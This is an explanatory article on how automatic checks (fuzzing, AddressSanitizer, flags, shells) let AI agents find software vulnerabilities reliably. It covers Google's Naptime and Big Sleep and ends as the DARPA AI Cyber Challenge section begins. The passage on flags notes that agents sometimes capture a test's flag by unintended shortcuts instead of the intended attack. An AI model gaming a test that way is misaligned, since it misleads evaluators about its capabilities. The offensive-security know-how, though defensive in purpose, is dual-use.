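# Automatic checks on AI cyber offense: fuzzing, sanitizers, flags and working exploits

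## The skeptical argument and the checks that bear on it

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone make a program do what its security rules forbid. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain something forbidden, such as the ability to run one's own code on someone else's machine. Defenders look for vulnerabilities to repair them, while attackers look for them to use them. Both especially value zero-days, which are vulnerabilities the software's makers don't yet know about. For decades, people searched for vulnerabilities by reading code and using automatic testing tools. Since about 2024, large language models have done a growing share of this work. They work as agents that read source code, guess where a flaw might be, write an input that should expose it, run the program and try again.

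AI cyber offense is unusual in that a machine can often check whether an answer is right. Anyone can find out whether an input crashes a program by running it, whereas judging a legal opinion takes a competent reader. An automatic test that accepts or rejects a proposed result is called a checker, though many papers use "verifier" or "oracle". Checkers matter beyond bug-hunting because a common reason for not worrying much about AI agents is that language models make too many mistakes, and a checker can filter out wrong answers.

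### The argument from unreliability, and the reply

In its short form the skeptical argument goes like this:

1. A damaging cyberattack takes many steps that depend on one another. The attacker has to find a flaw, understand it, turn it into a working exploit and then do something with the access.
2. A language model makes mistakes at every step, because it produces likely text and has no dependable model of the program or network in front of it.
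3. Mistakes compound along the chain.
4. The model cannot reliably recognize its own mistakes, so asking it to check its work does not help.
5. Left to itself, then, a language model will nearly always fail at anything long enough to be dangerous, and most of what it hands over will be plausible nonsense.

The third step of the argument is arithmetic. If each step in a chain succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of 20 steps succeeds about 12% of the time and a chain of 50 about 0.5% of the time. Machine learning researchers call this decline the curse of horizon, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) describes it as a "folklore principle" found in fields from imitation learning to the simulation of physical systems. The experimental support for steps 2 and 4 of the argument came from planning tests on models from 2023 and 2024, notably those in *LLMs Can't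 Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), which also sets out the standard reply.

The reply is that an unreliable generator can be part of a reliable system if the system outputs only answers accepted by a checker that never accepts a wrong one. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) applied this remedy to o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model that still failed on harder plans. Step 4 of the skeptical argument then no longer supports its conclusion, since the model doesn't need to know when it is wrong. Step 3 is also weaker if intermediate steps can be checked. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Without checks, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. With a checker after every step and the freedom to retry that step, it needs two attempts per step on average, or 40 in all.

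That freedom to retry may not extend to real attacks. A researcher attacking a copy of a program on a private machine can fail a million times unnoticed, but an intruder on a company's network may get only one failure before an alarm goes off. The reply also applies only where a checker exists, which depends on the task and not on how capable the model is. So most of the disagreement is about which parts of an attack have a checker and what that checker establishes.

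### Soundness, completeness and two formulas

A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong result and complete if it never rejects a right one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A program that checks mathematical proofs line by line is the standard example of a sound checker. Unit tests, which compare a program's outputs with the expected ones for a handful of inputs, are neither sound nor complete.

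A checker does more harm by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out that when a checker rejects a right answer, one can generate more answers until a right one is accepted. This fails if the checker rejects every right answer, but they doubt that happens in practice. However, generating more answers does not reveal that an accepted answer was wrong.

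A little notation makes the asymmetry exact. Let p be the share of candidates that are right, s the chance that the checker accepts a right candidate, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A sound checker has f = 0 and a complete one has s = 1. Of all candidates, a share ps are right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. The precision, meaning the share of accepted results that are right, is therefore

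precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a hypothetical model is right once in a hundred tries, and a checker accepts 95% of right answers. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are right and the checker accepts 95 of them. The share of accepted answers that are right then depends on how many of the 9,900 wrong ones the checker also accepts.

| f | Right results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Precision |
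|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 1 | 99% |
| 0 | 95 | 0 | 100% |

If a checker is correct 95% of the time in both directions but only one candidate in 100 is right, five out of six results it accepts are wrong. This is because wrongly accepting 5% of the 99 wrong candidates yields about five false results for each right one. Lower completeness does not have this effect. In the bottom row, cutting s from 95% to 50% leaves precision at 100%, though the system misses more right answers.

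Persistence does not cure a leaky checker. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that a system submits a right answer after N tries, if it picks at random among the candidates that its checker accepted. Write A for the overall chance of acceptance, ps + (1 − p)f. Then

chance of success = precision × (1 − (1 − A)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the first stays fixed, so the success rate levels off at the precision. In the invented example with f = 5%, success is about 7% after ten tries and 16% after either a hundred or a million. With f = 0, the same model exceeds 60% at a hundred tries and reaches 99% at five hundred. In Iyengar's data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model given thousands of tries at each of 128 competition mathematics problems produced a right answer at least once for 98% of them. The model had no means of telling which answers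 were right, and a majority vote among them picked the right one only about 43% of the time.

The other formula concerns money. Suppose f is zero. Each candidate costs something to generate and something to check, and a share ps of candidates end as confirmed successes, so that on average one success takes 1/(ps) candidates:

cost per confirmed success = (generation cost + checking cost) / (ps)

If each candidate costs $1 and each check costs five cents (both invented prices), a confirmed result costs about $111 with a model that is right 1% of the time and about $1,105 with one that is right 0.1% of the time. As long as the checker is sound, using the less reliable model raises the cost of a confirmed result but doesn't lower its quality.

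With an unsound check, someone has to read and sort the accepted results. In the 5% row of the table, there are about six reports to read for each real find. If an expert's time costs $200 a report, the reading costs over $1,200 per find, more than ten times the cost of the computing. A volunteer who maintains a software library is in roughly this position when they receive a stream of AI-written bug reports with nothing attached that anyone can run.

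The cost formula also supports part of the skeptical argument. If the only check comes at the end of a long task, p is the chance of getting the entire chain right, which shrinks exponentially with length. For the 20-step task with even odds at each step, p is about one in a million, so at a dollar a try the task costs about a million dollars. A final check guarantees the result but doesn't make it affordable. Long attacks become cheap only if intermediate results can also be checked automatically, or if the model gets better at each step.

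Neither p nor f is constant, and Iyengar's measurements show how much this matters. The same Llama model solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have solved 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Where p is zero, even a perfect checker will reject every attempt. The reply therefore applies only to the correctness of what passes the check, and gives no assurance about any particular flaw in any particular program.

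The false-acceptance rate depends on which model wrote the programs. On HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks, the standard unit tests let through 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak model (Vicuna-7B) and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes are closer to being right, so a fixed set of tests catches fewer of them. Stroebl and colleagues found that a weak model's accepted programs are still wrong more often than a strong model's. The strong model has a higher false-acceptance rate (f in the formula), but it also writes correct programs more often (p), by enough to outweigh the higher f. Adding more checkers does not always help. When eight language models judged answers to a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight.

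All of this is a strong case for preferring checkers that run something to those that only read it. Software security is one of the few fields with many checkers that run something. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, listed "Perfect Verification" among their principles for AI bug-hunting because one can set up the task so that a machine confirms each proposed solution "with absolute certainty". Whether that certainty applies to the claim of interest depends on the check.

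### Fuzzing: crashes as evidence

Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for crashes. It is much older than language models and is the purest case of the reply above. The generator has no understanding of the program and its p is tiny, but fuzzing works because each try takes almost no compute and a crash is hard to mistake.

Blind random inputs get stuck early. A program that reads images will reject random bytes at the first line of the file, and everything behind that line goes untested. Coverage-guided fuzzing gets past this by keeping track of which parts of the code each input reaches. The tool that made the method popular was AFL, which Michal Zalewski wrote and whose documentation Google still hosts as Google's *american fuzzy lop*. AFL starts from a few small, valid files that the user supplies. Beforehand, a special compiler has planted markers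 at the points where the program's execution can branch, so that every run leaves a record of the route it took. The fuzzer then repeats one cycle:

1. Take the next file from the queue.
2. Trim it to the shortest version that leaves the program's behavior unchanged.
3. Mutate it over and over, changing, inserting and deleting bytes, and run the program on each variant.
4. If a variant makes the program take a branch that no earlier input took, add that variant to the queue. Otherwise discard it.
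5. Set aside any variant that crashes the program or makes it hang, and go back to the start.

Coverage guidance can greatly reduce the number of guesses a fuzzer needs. The documentation for *libFuzzer*, a widely used fuzzer from the open-source compiler project LLVM, includes a toy program that deliberately stops if its input begins with "HI!". Random guessing would need about 17 million tries on average to match those three bytes. A coverage-guided fuzzer detects when an input starts with "H", keeps that input, and then only has to find the next letter. In the sample run, it recorded progress at inputs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696, and found "HI!" soon afterwards.

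Many targets are libraries, collections of code that do nothing until another program calls them. To fuzz a library, someone has to write a harness, a small program that feeds it test inputs. For libFuzzer, a harness is a single function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. It must handle any input, including empty and enormous ones, and should behave the same way every time it gets the same input. The documentation advises keeping each harness narrow, so a library that reads four file formats gets four harnesses. Harnesses are dull to write, but they matter because the fuzzer can only find flaws in code that some harness reaches.

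AFL counts a crash when the operating system kills the program with a fatal signal, for instance after it touches memory it does not own. It counts a hang when a run exceeds a time limit, by default at least a second. By default, libFuzzer also treats an input as a failure if it takes more than 20 minutes or uses more than about two gigabytes of memory. When libFuzzer hits a fault, it stops and saves the input that caused it to disk. If that file triggers the flaw every time someone runs it, it is a proof of vulnerability (many sources say "proof of concept"), and a skeptical maintainer can replay it without trusting whoever or whatever found it.

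*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models find bugs, sets careful rules for when a crash counts. The system runs the model's input three times, and all three runs must crash with the same signature. The signature consists of the type of fault and the names of up to three functions on the path to it. The run must also print something that a reader can diagnose, and the fault must not lie in the harness, since a badly written harness can cause a crash itself. The signature does not identify the cause of a crash, so one defect that the program can reach by two routes may show up as two crashes. AFL can overcount in a similar way, and Google warns users to expect somewhat inflated counts early in a run.

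When a fuzzer accepts an input, it proves that one build of a program fails on that input when one harness delivers it. The failure may be a memory error or a failed assertion, which is a check that programmers write into their code to halt the program if an assumption is false. An attacker who can trigger an assertion can usually crash the program but do nothing else with it. Glazunov and Brand examined a set of memory-corruption exercises and found that several had an assertion near the program's entry point that models could trigger with a trivial input. The checker recorded a crash even though the model had never reached the flaw the exercise was about. In Sheng and colleagues' benchmark, 45 of the 77 challenges come from memory-safety bugs and 32 from other faults, such as uncaught exceptions and requests for excessive amounts of memory.

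Whether an attacker could exploit a crash is a separate question that may take an expert days to settle, as acknowledged in the AFL documentation. AFL has a mode that explores variations on a crash to help with this judgment. The soundness of a check therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. A reproducible crash has an f of practically zero for the claim "this input makes this program fail", but a considerably higher f for the claim "this is a security hole".

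### Sanitizers: catching errors that do not crash

Watching only for crashes also misses many errors. Programs in C and C++ manage memory by hand, and one that writes a byte past the end of a buffer will often keep running with neighboring data corrupted. Attackers favor these errors. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from Microsoft and Google that trace about 70% of security vulnerabilities in C and C++ code to memory safety. A sanitizer exposes such errors through checks that the compiler adds when it builds the program. When the program makes a forbidden memory access or a similar error, the sanitizer stops it and prints a report.

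The most important sanitizer is AddressSanitizer, which Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues presented in *AddressSanitizer* (2012). It keeps an up-to-date map, called shadow memory, of which bytes the program may access. Shadow memory holds one byte for every eight bytes of the program's own memory. A shadow byte of 0 means all eight bytes are accessible, a value k from 1 to 7 means only the first k are, and a negative value means none are, with different negative values for different reasons. To find the right shadow byte, the code it adds to the program divides the memory address by eight and adds a fixed offset, which takes very little computation.

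AddressSanitizer surrounds every block of memory the program requests with a strip of forbidden bytes called a redzone. When the program frees a block, the tool marks the whole block forbidden and quarantines it for a while before it can be reused. Before each read or write, the added code checks the shadow byte to see whether the access is allowed. For example, an array of ten bytes fills one group of eight, whose shadow byte is 0, and two bytes of the next group, whose shadow byte is 2. The program can read the tenth byte, which is the second in its group, but trying to read the eleventh stops the program immediately because that byte is the third in its group and 3 is more than 2. The report gives the kind of error, the line of code responsible, and where the program allocated the memory and, if relevant, freed it.

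AddressSanitizer turns an error that used to corrupt data silently into an immediate crash, which any fuzzer or language model can use as a signal. In its authors' benchmarks, it slowed programs by 73% on average and more than tripled their memory use. People accept this in testing but not in production, and LLVM's current documentation, *AddressSanitizer*, warns against shipping the tool inside finished software.

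Serebryany and colleagues state that AddressSanitizer has no false positives, and they describe the false reports that came up during development, all of which they fixed. In one case the compiler had merged two small reads into a larger one that extended harmlessly past the edge of an object. The LLVM project tells users who believe they have found a false alarm to look again, except with an additional check on containers such as C++ vectors, which can raise false alarms if only part of a program is instrumented. This is about as close to f = 0 as practical software gets, at least for the claim that the program made a memory access that its language forbids.

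AddressSanitizer does not catch every memory error. If a program writes far enough past the end of a block, the write skips the redzone and lands in another block that the program is allowed to access, so the shadow map shows no error. If the program uses freed memory after so many other allocations that the block has left the quarantine, the old address may already have been reallocated, and the access looks valid. The tool can also miss an access that straddles the edge of a block at an odd alignment. The designers knew about this last gap and left it open because every fix they tried slowed down the common case.

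A companion tool, LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer* (UBSan), catches many operations whose behavior the C and C++ standards leave undefined, which means compilers can handle them in any way. Examples include sums too large for their number type, shifts by an impossible number of bits, and null or misaligned pointers. These errors matter for security because a length that silently wraps round to a small number is a common cause of memory errors. Most UBSan checks print a message and let the program continue, so anyone who counts crashes has to switch on the option that stops it. Some optional checks also flag behavior that the standard permits but programmers seldom intend, such as wrap-around in unsigned numbers. A report from one of these checks shows that the behavior occurred, but it may well have been deliberate.

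OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google has run since 2016, combines these pieces by fuzzing open-source projects around the clock with sanitizers switched on. Google (2017) reported that by May 2017 the service covered 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of which Google classed as potential security vulnerabilities. A count of crashes can therefore overstate the number of possible security holes, since nearly all of these crashes were good evidence of a bug but only about a quarter pointed to a possible hole. The service has since grown to more than 1,000 projects, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*, it had helped maintainers fix over 11,000 vulnerabilities by November 2024.

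Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, credit OSS-Fuzz with a "near-zero false positive rate" and contrast it with AI scanners that only read code, which they say often produce many false alarms. They work for Google and are describing a Google service, but their claim is supported by how fuzzing works, since a report with a replayable crash has already passed a test that other reports have not. *FuzzingBrain V2*, which comes from outside Google, makes the same complaint that without an input to run, a security team cannot tell a model's real finding from a hallucination. It therefore defines a vulnerability as a place in the code where some input makes a sanitizer report a crash on every run. This definition is admirably strict about evidence, but it counts crashes that no attacker would bother with and leaves out every flaw that does not crash.

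Language models and fuzzers have complementary weaknesses. Random mutation almost never satisfies a checksum, a number at the end of a file that has to agree with everything before it, and it does badly at protocols that require several correct messages in a row. A model that reads the code can work out what the program expects and write an input it will accept. The sanitizer works the same way wherever the input came from, so a better model raises p without changing f.

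### Flags and shells: evidence of a break-in

Crashes and sanitizer reports show that something is broken, but not that an attacker can gain from it. Showing that requires a test based on an outcome the system cannot produce in normal operation. Glazunov and Brand describe a simple version, a set of exercises in which the model has to make a small program print a score that the program's ordinary logic can never reach, so the score appears only if something has overridden that logic.

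A flag applies the principle to whole machines. It is a secret string that the designers of a test place where only a successful attack can read it. The name comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which teams of hackers prove a break-in by handing in such a string. The check requires no judgment because it only compares the submitted string with the flag. A long, random flag is practically impossible to guess. For example, a string with 128 random bits has more than 10^38 possible values.

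A correct flag proves that whoever submitted it had access to the secret, but not how they got it. The designers may have meant the agent to break a login system, and the agent may instead have found the flag in a log file, in a configuration file with careless permissions, or in a published solution to an old contest that was part of its training data. Whether that counts as cheating or as a valid attack depends on what one wants to learn from the test, since real intruders also use easier routes when they find them. Test designers generate a new flag for every run, which rules out memorized answers, and read the record of what the agent did to see how it got the flag.

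Flag checks also reject some successful attacks. An agent that takes full control of a machine but never opens the file containing the flag scores the same as one that achieved nothing. Flags also give no feedback on partial progress. Coverage-guided fuzzing works because the fuzzer can treat each new branch it reaches as a sign of progress. With only a flag at the end, a long task again faces the exponential growth in search effort described earlier, unless the agent finds other signals to guide it.

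A shell is a command prompt on the target machine, and getting one shows that an exploit worked. It is stronger evidence than a crash because it shows that the attacker can run commands of their choice on that machine. An agent may have opened a shell on its own machine by mistake, so a careful checker uses the shell to run a harmless command whose output could only come from the target, such as reading back a random value that the checker has just placed there. It also checks which user account the shell runs under.

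A shell proves that the exploit can run commands with the privileges of that account, on that version of the software, with whatever defenses the test machine had switched on. Those defenses matter because modern operating systems scramble the layout of memory and block data from being executed as code to keep memory errors from leading to a shell. An exploit that works with those protections off may be useless against an ordinary machine. Some exploits also depend on a race between two events inside the machine and work only one time in twenty, so a single success doesn't show how often the exploit will work.

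### When nothing is accepted

An attempt that passes any of these checks proves that the system has a flaw, but even a million failed attempts don't prove that it has none. In Sheng and colleagues' benchmark, each of the 77 challenges contains a confirmed flaw that a known input triggers. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the three models tested, crashed 60 of them, and none of the three crashed 13 of them. Someone who knew only those results might have wrongly concluded that the 13 programs were sound.

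A fuzzer can report no bugs because of its generator, the sanitizer's blind spots or the harness. The harness was the limit in a 2024 case, when the OSS-Fuzz team had a language model write additional harnesses and found 26 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine. One had been in OpenSSL, the library that handles encryption for most secure websites, for two decades. The new harnesses let the same sanitizers check more code.

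Memory checks can't detect logic flaws, in which the program runs normally but allows something its designers meant to forbid. For example, an online shop might show one customer's invoices to another who asks for them by number. Every memory access is legal and nothing crashes. Programmers can sometimes turn such a flaw into a crash by adding code that halts the program when a rule is broken. The AFL documentation suggests running two libraries that should do the same arithmetic on the same input and stopping if they disagree, and reports that this approach has found quite a few interesting bugs. Such checks work only where someone has stated the rule in code, and often nobody has done that for rules about who may see whose invoices.

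## Google's Naptime and Big Sleep

Google's Project Zero began giving language models access to these checks in mid-2023. The researchers called their framework Project Naptime because it might one day let them nap while it did their jobs. Glazunov and Brand described it in June 2024 in response to CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta. Meta's researchers had found that no model did very well on the tests, and concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defense.

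Glazunov and Brand thought Meta's tests were unrealistically difficult. Each model received the source code of a program and had to reply with one string that would break it. The model could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a wrong answer. Human researchers form a guess, test it and revise it, so a model that fails Meta's tests might still do well if it could work the same way.

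### Naptime's principles and tools

Naptime follows five principles. The model should have room to reason at length, a program it can interact with, and specialized tools. A machine should verify its answers, a principle called "Perfect Verification". The system should also make many separate attempts at each problem, because models turned out to be bad at weighing several hypotheses within one attempt. Automatic verification makes these attempts worthwhile, since a machine can test them all and keep whichever works.

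Glazunov and Brand thought this kind of confirmation helped explain why fuzzing had become much more widely used than tools that only analyze source code. In Naptime, success typically meant crashing the program, so the certainty they claimed for the principle applies only to whether the crash happened.

The model has four tools:

- A code browser shows the definition of any function or variable and the places where the program uses it.
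- A Python environment, closed off from the rest of the machine, does exact arithmetic and builds complicated inputs.
- A debugger runs the program, which the researchers compiled with AddressSanitizer, and can pause it so that the model can inspect values in memory.
- A reporter lets the model announce success or give up.

When the model reports success, a separate controller checks whether the program crashed, so the model has no influence over the verdict.

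Glazunov and Brand ran four models on Meta's buffer overflow tests, first with Meta's original prompt and then in Naptime, where each attempt could take up to 16 steps. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Model | Original prompt, 1 try | Original prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
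| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

Project Zero advertised an improvement of up to 20 times, from the 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00. The lower score came from a single try and the higher one from many, but GPT-4 Turbo's gain is large even at one try each. Repeating the original prompt helped much less. Its successes were all partial solutions worth half marks, so Glazunov and Brand expected its scores to level off around 0.50 however many tries the models had. Most of the improvement came from letting the model see what its inputs did.

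The two weaker models gained little, partly because they struggled to string several tool calls together and partly because they weren't told in the prompt that the task was to exploit a vulnerability. Adding a sentence that explained this raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to 0.72.

A harder set of tests required the model to crash a program through memory corruption. Rebuilding the programs with AddressSanitizer as the checker doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-try score from 0.16 to 0.32, without any of Naptime's tools. With the tools and 20 tries, the model scored 0.76. That score fell to 0.55 after Glazunov and Brand removed an assertion that models could trigger with a trivial input.

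Glazunov and Brand wrote that the tools needed substantial progress before they could matter to a security researcher's daily work. Every exercise contains a flaw, and the model always reaches it through the program's input. In a large system, though, much of a researcher's effort goes into deciding where to look and what an attacker could control.

### The first discovery in SQLite

Naptime soon grew into Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind, and the team tried it on SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine. Team Atlanta, a competitor in the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, had found a bug in SQLite earlier in 2024, and the Big Sleep team wanted to see whether the agent could find a more serious one. According to Project Zero, the team made the search easier by giving the agent a starting point. Attackers often study a recently fixed flaw and search for a similar one nearby,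 which researchers call variant analysis. The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code, discarded the trivial ones, and gave the agent each remaining change with its description, asking it to find related problems still in the code.

In the successful run, the agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro and started from a large change to the way SQLite plans certain queries. It guessed that the code might mishandle the conditions in a query, read the relevant functions, and adapted a test that came with the change. The test failed without causing a crash because it relied on an add-on missing from the team's build of SQLite. The agent used the error message to work out what was missing, then searched the source code for a built-in feature to use instead and wrote a new test around it. The new test triggered an assertion failure and crashed the program.

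The flaw differed slightly from the one the agent had been looking for. SQLite has a field that normally holds a column number but can also hold −1, which stands for the row's identifier. One function did not handle −1, so it could write before the start of a small array.

Before the crash, the agent had been vague about what "incorrect constraint handling" it was trying to trigger. Afterwards it traced the failure to the field and the special value, wrote a test for exactly that case, and produced a summary that the team considered almost ready to send to the developers. The check gave the agent feedback as well as filtering its results. The success formulas given earlier assume that every try is independent and equally likely to be right, but here the agent learned from the failed test what to change and from the crash what to explain. It was better placed than the skeptical argument assumes,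 because it did not have to notice its mistakes unaided.

The crash did not show that the flaw was dangerous, because the assertion existed only in the debugging build the team had given the agent. The researchers had to work out what an ordinary build would do. They found that the stray write would corrupt a pointer the program uses moments later, which probably makes the flaw exploitable. They reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it appeared in an official release.

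Google called this the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used real-world software. Google acknowledged that AI tools had already found other kinds of vulnerability, according to ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability*. The team's account follows a single successful run and gives no count of the failures, so it shows that the method can work but not how often.

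### Why fuzzing had missed it

SQLite is among the more heavily fuzzed programs, and the input that triggers this flaw is short. Fuzzers had missed it mainly because of their harnesses. OSS-Fuzz's harness left out the feature containing the flaw, and another harness contained an older version of the function that predated the mistake. A third setup would have tested the same program that Big Sleep examined, but few people seem to have used it.

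The team ran AFL on that program to find out whether a fuzzer with the right harness could have caught the flaw. The starting files contained the necessary keywords, but AFL had not found the flaw after 150 CPU-hours. Adding the keywords to the fuzzer's dictionary didn't solve the problem. AFL seemed to find the flaw quickly only if it started from an example very close to the crashing input. Coverage was a poor guide, probably because the crash depended on the value of a field and not on which branches the program took to get there.

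This was not a fair test of fuzzing in general, because most of AFL's random changes to a database query produce something that SQLite rejects as bad grammar. A fuzzer that knows the grammar wastes far fewer tries. The team acknowledged this and thought a target-specific fuzzer would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities.

### A flaw that attackers already had

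In July 2025, Google announced the discovery of another flaw in SQLite. In *A summer of security*, Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, described CVE-2025-6965 as a critical flaw that only attackers knew about and were about to use. (A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities.) Walker believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the wild.

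Google's threat intelligence staff had found traces of attackers preparing to use a zero-day but could not identify the flaw, as a spokesperson explained in The Record's *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. They passed these clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate it. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, adds that a person doing the same job would have had to study two versions of the source code and spot the vulnerability by hand. If so, a code change helped narrow down where to look, as it did in the 2024 experiment.

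Outsiders can confirm that the flaw existed, but they have only Google's word for the rest of the story. Google declined to tell The Record who the attackers were or what the clues had been. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that the company also refused to explain how it had stopped them. A crash can show that Big Sleep found a real flaw, but not that the attackers planned to use that flaw or were about to strike.

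### Larger batches and the FFmpeg dispute

About three weeks later, Google published a list of 20 more vulnerabilities, without technical details because the maintainers had not yet fixed them. According to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*, they affected software including a graphics engine, an image converter, printer filters and the Redis database, and their potential impact ranged from low to high. Big Sleep found and reproduced each one without human help. TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues in open source* notes that a human expert still reviewed the findings before Google reported them. Reproduction had already confirmed that the program failed, but Google evidently still wanted a person to judge the report.

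Some of Big Sleep's later discoveries were in widely used software. Hackread's *Google Big Sleep AI Tool Finds Critical Chrome Vulnerability* describes a 2025 flaw in Chrome's graphics code with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Apple that November credited Big Sleep with finding five flaws in WebKit, Safari's engine, that could crash the browser or corrupt its memory.

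FFmpeg's maintainers were less pleased with a bug report from Google. FFmpeg is a video and audio library that Chrome, Firefox, YouTube and the VLC player all use, and volunteers write nearly all of it. In October 2025 the maintainers patched a flaw that Big Sleep had found in the code for decoding an old video format. The patch concerned the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a game from 1995. *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* (Rudra, 2025) recounts that the maintainers called the report "CVE slop" and asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar corporations to run AI over people's hobby code and then expect volunteers to fix what it finds.

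Google's disclosure policy added to the irritation. Google publicly announces that it has found a vulnerability within a week of reporting it, and a 90-day disclosure deadline applies whether or not a patch is ready. According to TechSpot, supporters such as Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard replied that publishing information about vulnerabilities serves the public, even if it makes more work for maintainers. The article also mentions Nick Wellnhofer, who stepped down as maintainer of the XML library libxml2 and blamed the volume of minor security reports and the lack of pay.

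The maintainers' complaint was about who should do the repairs, and a better checker would not resolve it. The cost formula given earlier covers generating and checking a result but not fixing the flaw, which here fell to people Google does not employ. If checking becomes easier but fixing does not, even entirely correct reports can overwhelm a small project. The flaw still matters despite the game's age, because an attacker can choose which kind of file to send and so reach even an obscure decoder wherever it is switched on.

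Google has partly conceded the point about repairs. In October 2025 it introduced CodeMender, an agent that writes patches, and Popa and Flynn (2025) wrote in *Introducing CodeMender* that people alone would find it increasingly difficult to keep up with AI's discoveries. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's own analysis, which was not specific to Big Sleep, found that AI-discovered vulnerabilities were more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. This is some evidence that AI does not mostly find trivial bugs.

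A year after the FFmpeg dispute, AI-generated reports about Google's own software overwhelmed its reviewers, but unlike the FFmpeg reports, these were invalid. Google therefore stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source reward program, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*.

### Big Sleep in 2026

By 2026 Big Sleep was part of Chrome's routine development. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) says that Big Sleep and CodeMender check all changes to the browser's code every 24 hours, and that in May alone this stopped over 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. Two consecutive releases of Chrome fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined. Google does not attribute that total to Big Sleep, and many of the bugs were presumably found by other means, including a separate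 Gemini-based agent that the Chrome team built in early 2026.

Unlike Naptime, the newer agent only reads source code, and a second "critic" model reviews its work. Proofs of vulnerability are run later, when an automatic process sorts the incoming reports. One bug the agent found had been in Chrome for more than 13 years and would have let an already compromised part of the browser trick the rest into reading files on the user's computer. From Google's description, this looks like a logic flaw, which a sanitizer would not have detected.

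*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) provides the best measurement of Big Sleep itself. It compares Big Sleep with Fuzzilli on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, and in 2024 the Big Sleep team thought that such a target-specific fuzzer would probably do at least as well as its agent. Both tools look for bugs in new code. Fuzzilli runs continuously and usually reaches a change within hours, while Big Sleep reviews changes once a day and writes a test for any bug it finds. The result of the comparison depends heavily on what one counts.

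| Reports, April to September 2026 | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 316 | 441 |
| Classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, excluding known duplicates | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep leads in the first row partly because it initially reported many configuration problems with little effect on security. Fuzzilli leads in the second partly because of duplicates. Google's system for handling crashes sometimes treats two crashes from the same flaw as separate bugs because their signatures differ slightly. When developers fix one, the other can no longer be reproduced, and the system closes it without human review. A report of a real crash can therefore give developers no new information. Only about a fifth of Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports reached the last row, compared with nearly half of Big Sleep's.

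The two tools also often found different bugs. Groß matched only 25% of the bugs across the two sets of reports, but this method tends to underestimate the overlap. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the estimated overlap was roughly 60%, which still leaves many that only one approach could find. The Chrome team says fuzzing remains especially good at finding bugs that arise from interactions between distant parts of the code.

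Big Sleep's lead of 45 to 37 is small and comes from one program over six months. Groß does not compare cost per bug, because Google has put some effort into making its fuzzing system efficient but has not done the same for Big Sleep.

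## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

Google has reported flaws that Big Sleep found, but nobody knows how many it missed in the same code. A competition with planted flaws can measure how many a system misses, because the organizers know which flaws they planted. The largest so far is the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Entrants built cyber reasoning systems, which find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge set a similar task using simplified programs, but AIxCC used real open-source software and gave teams access to language models.

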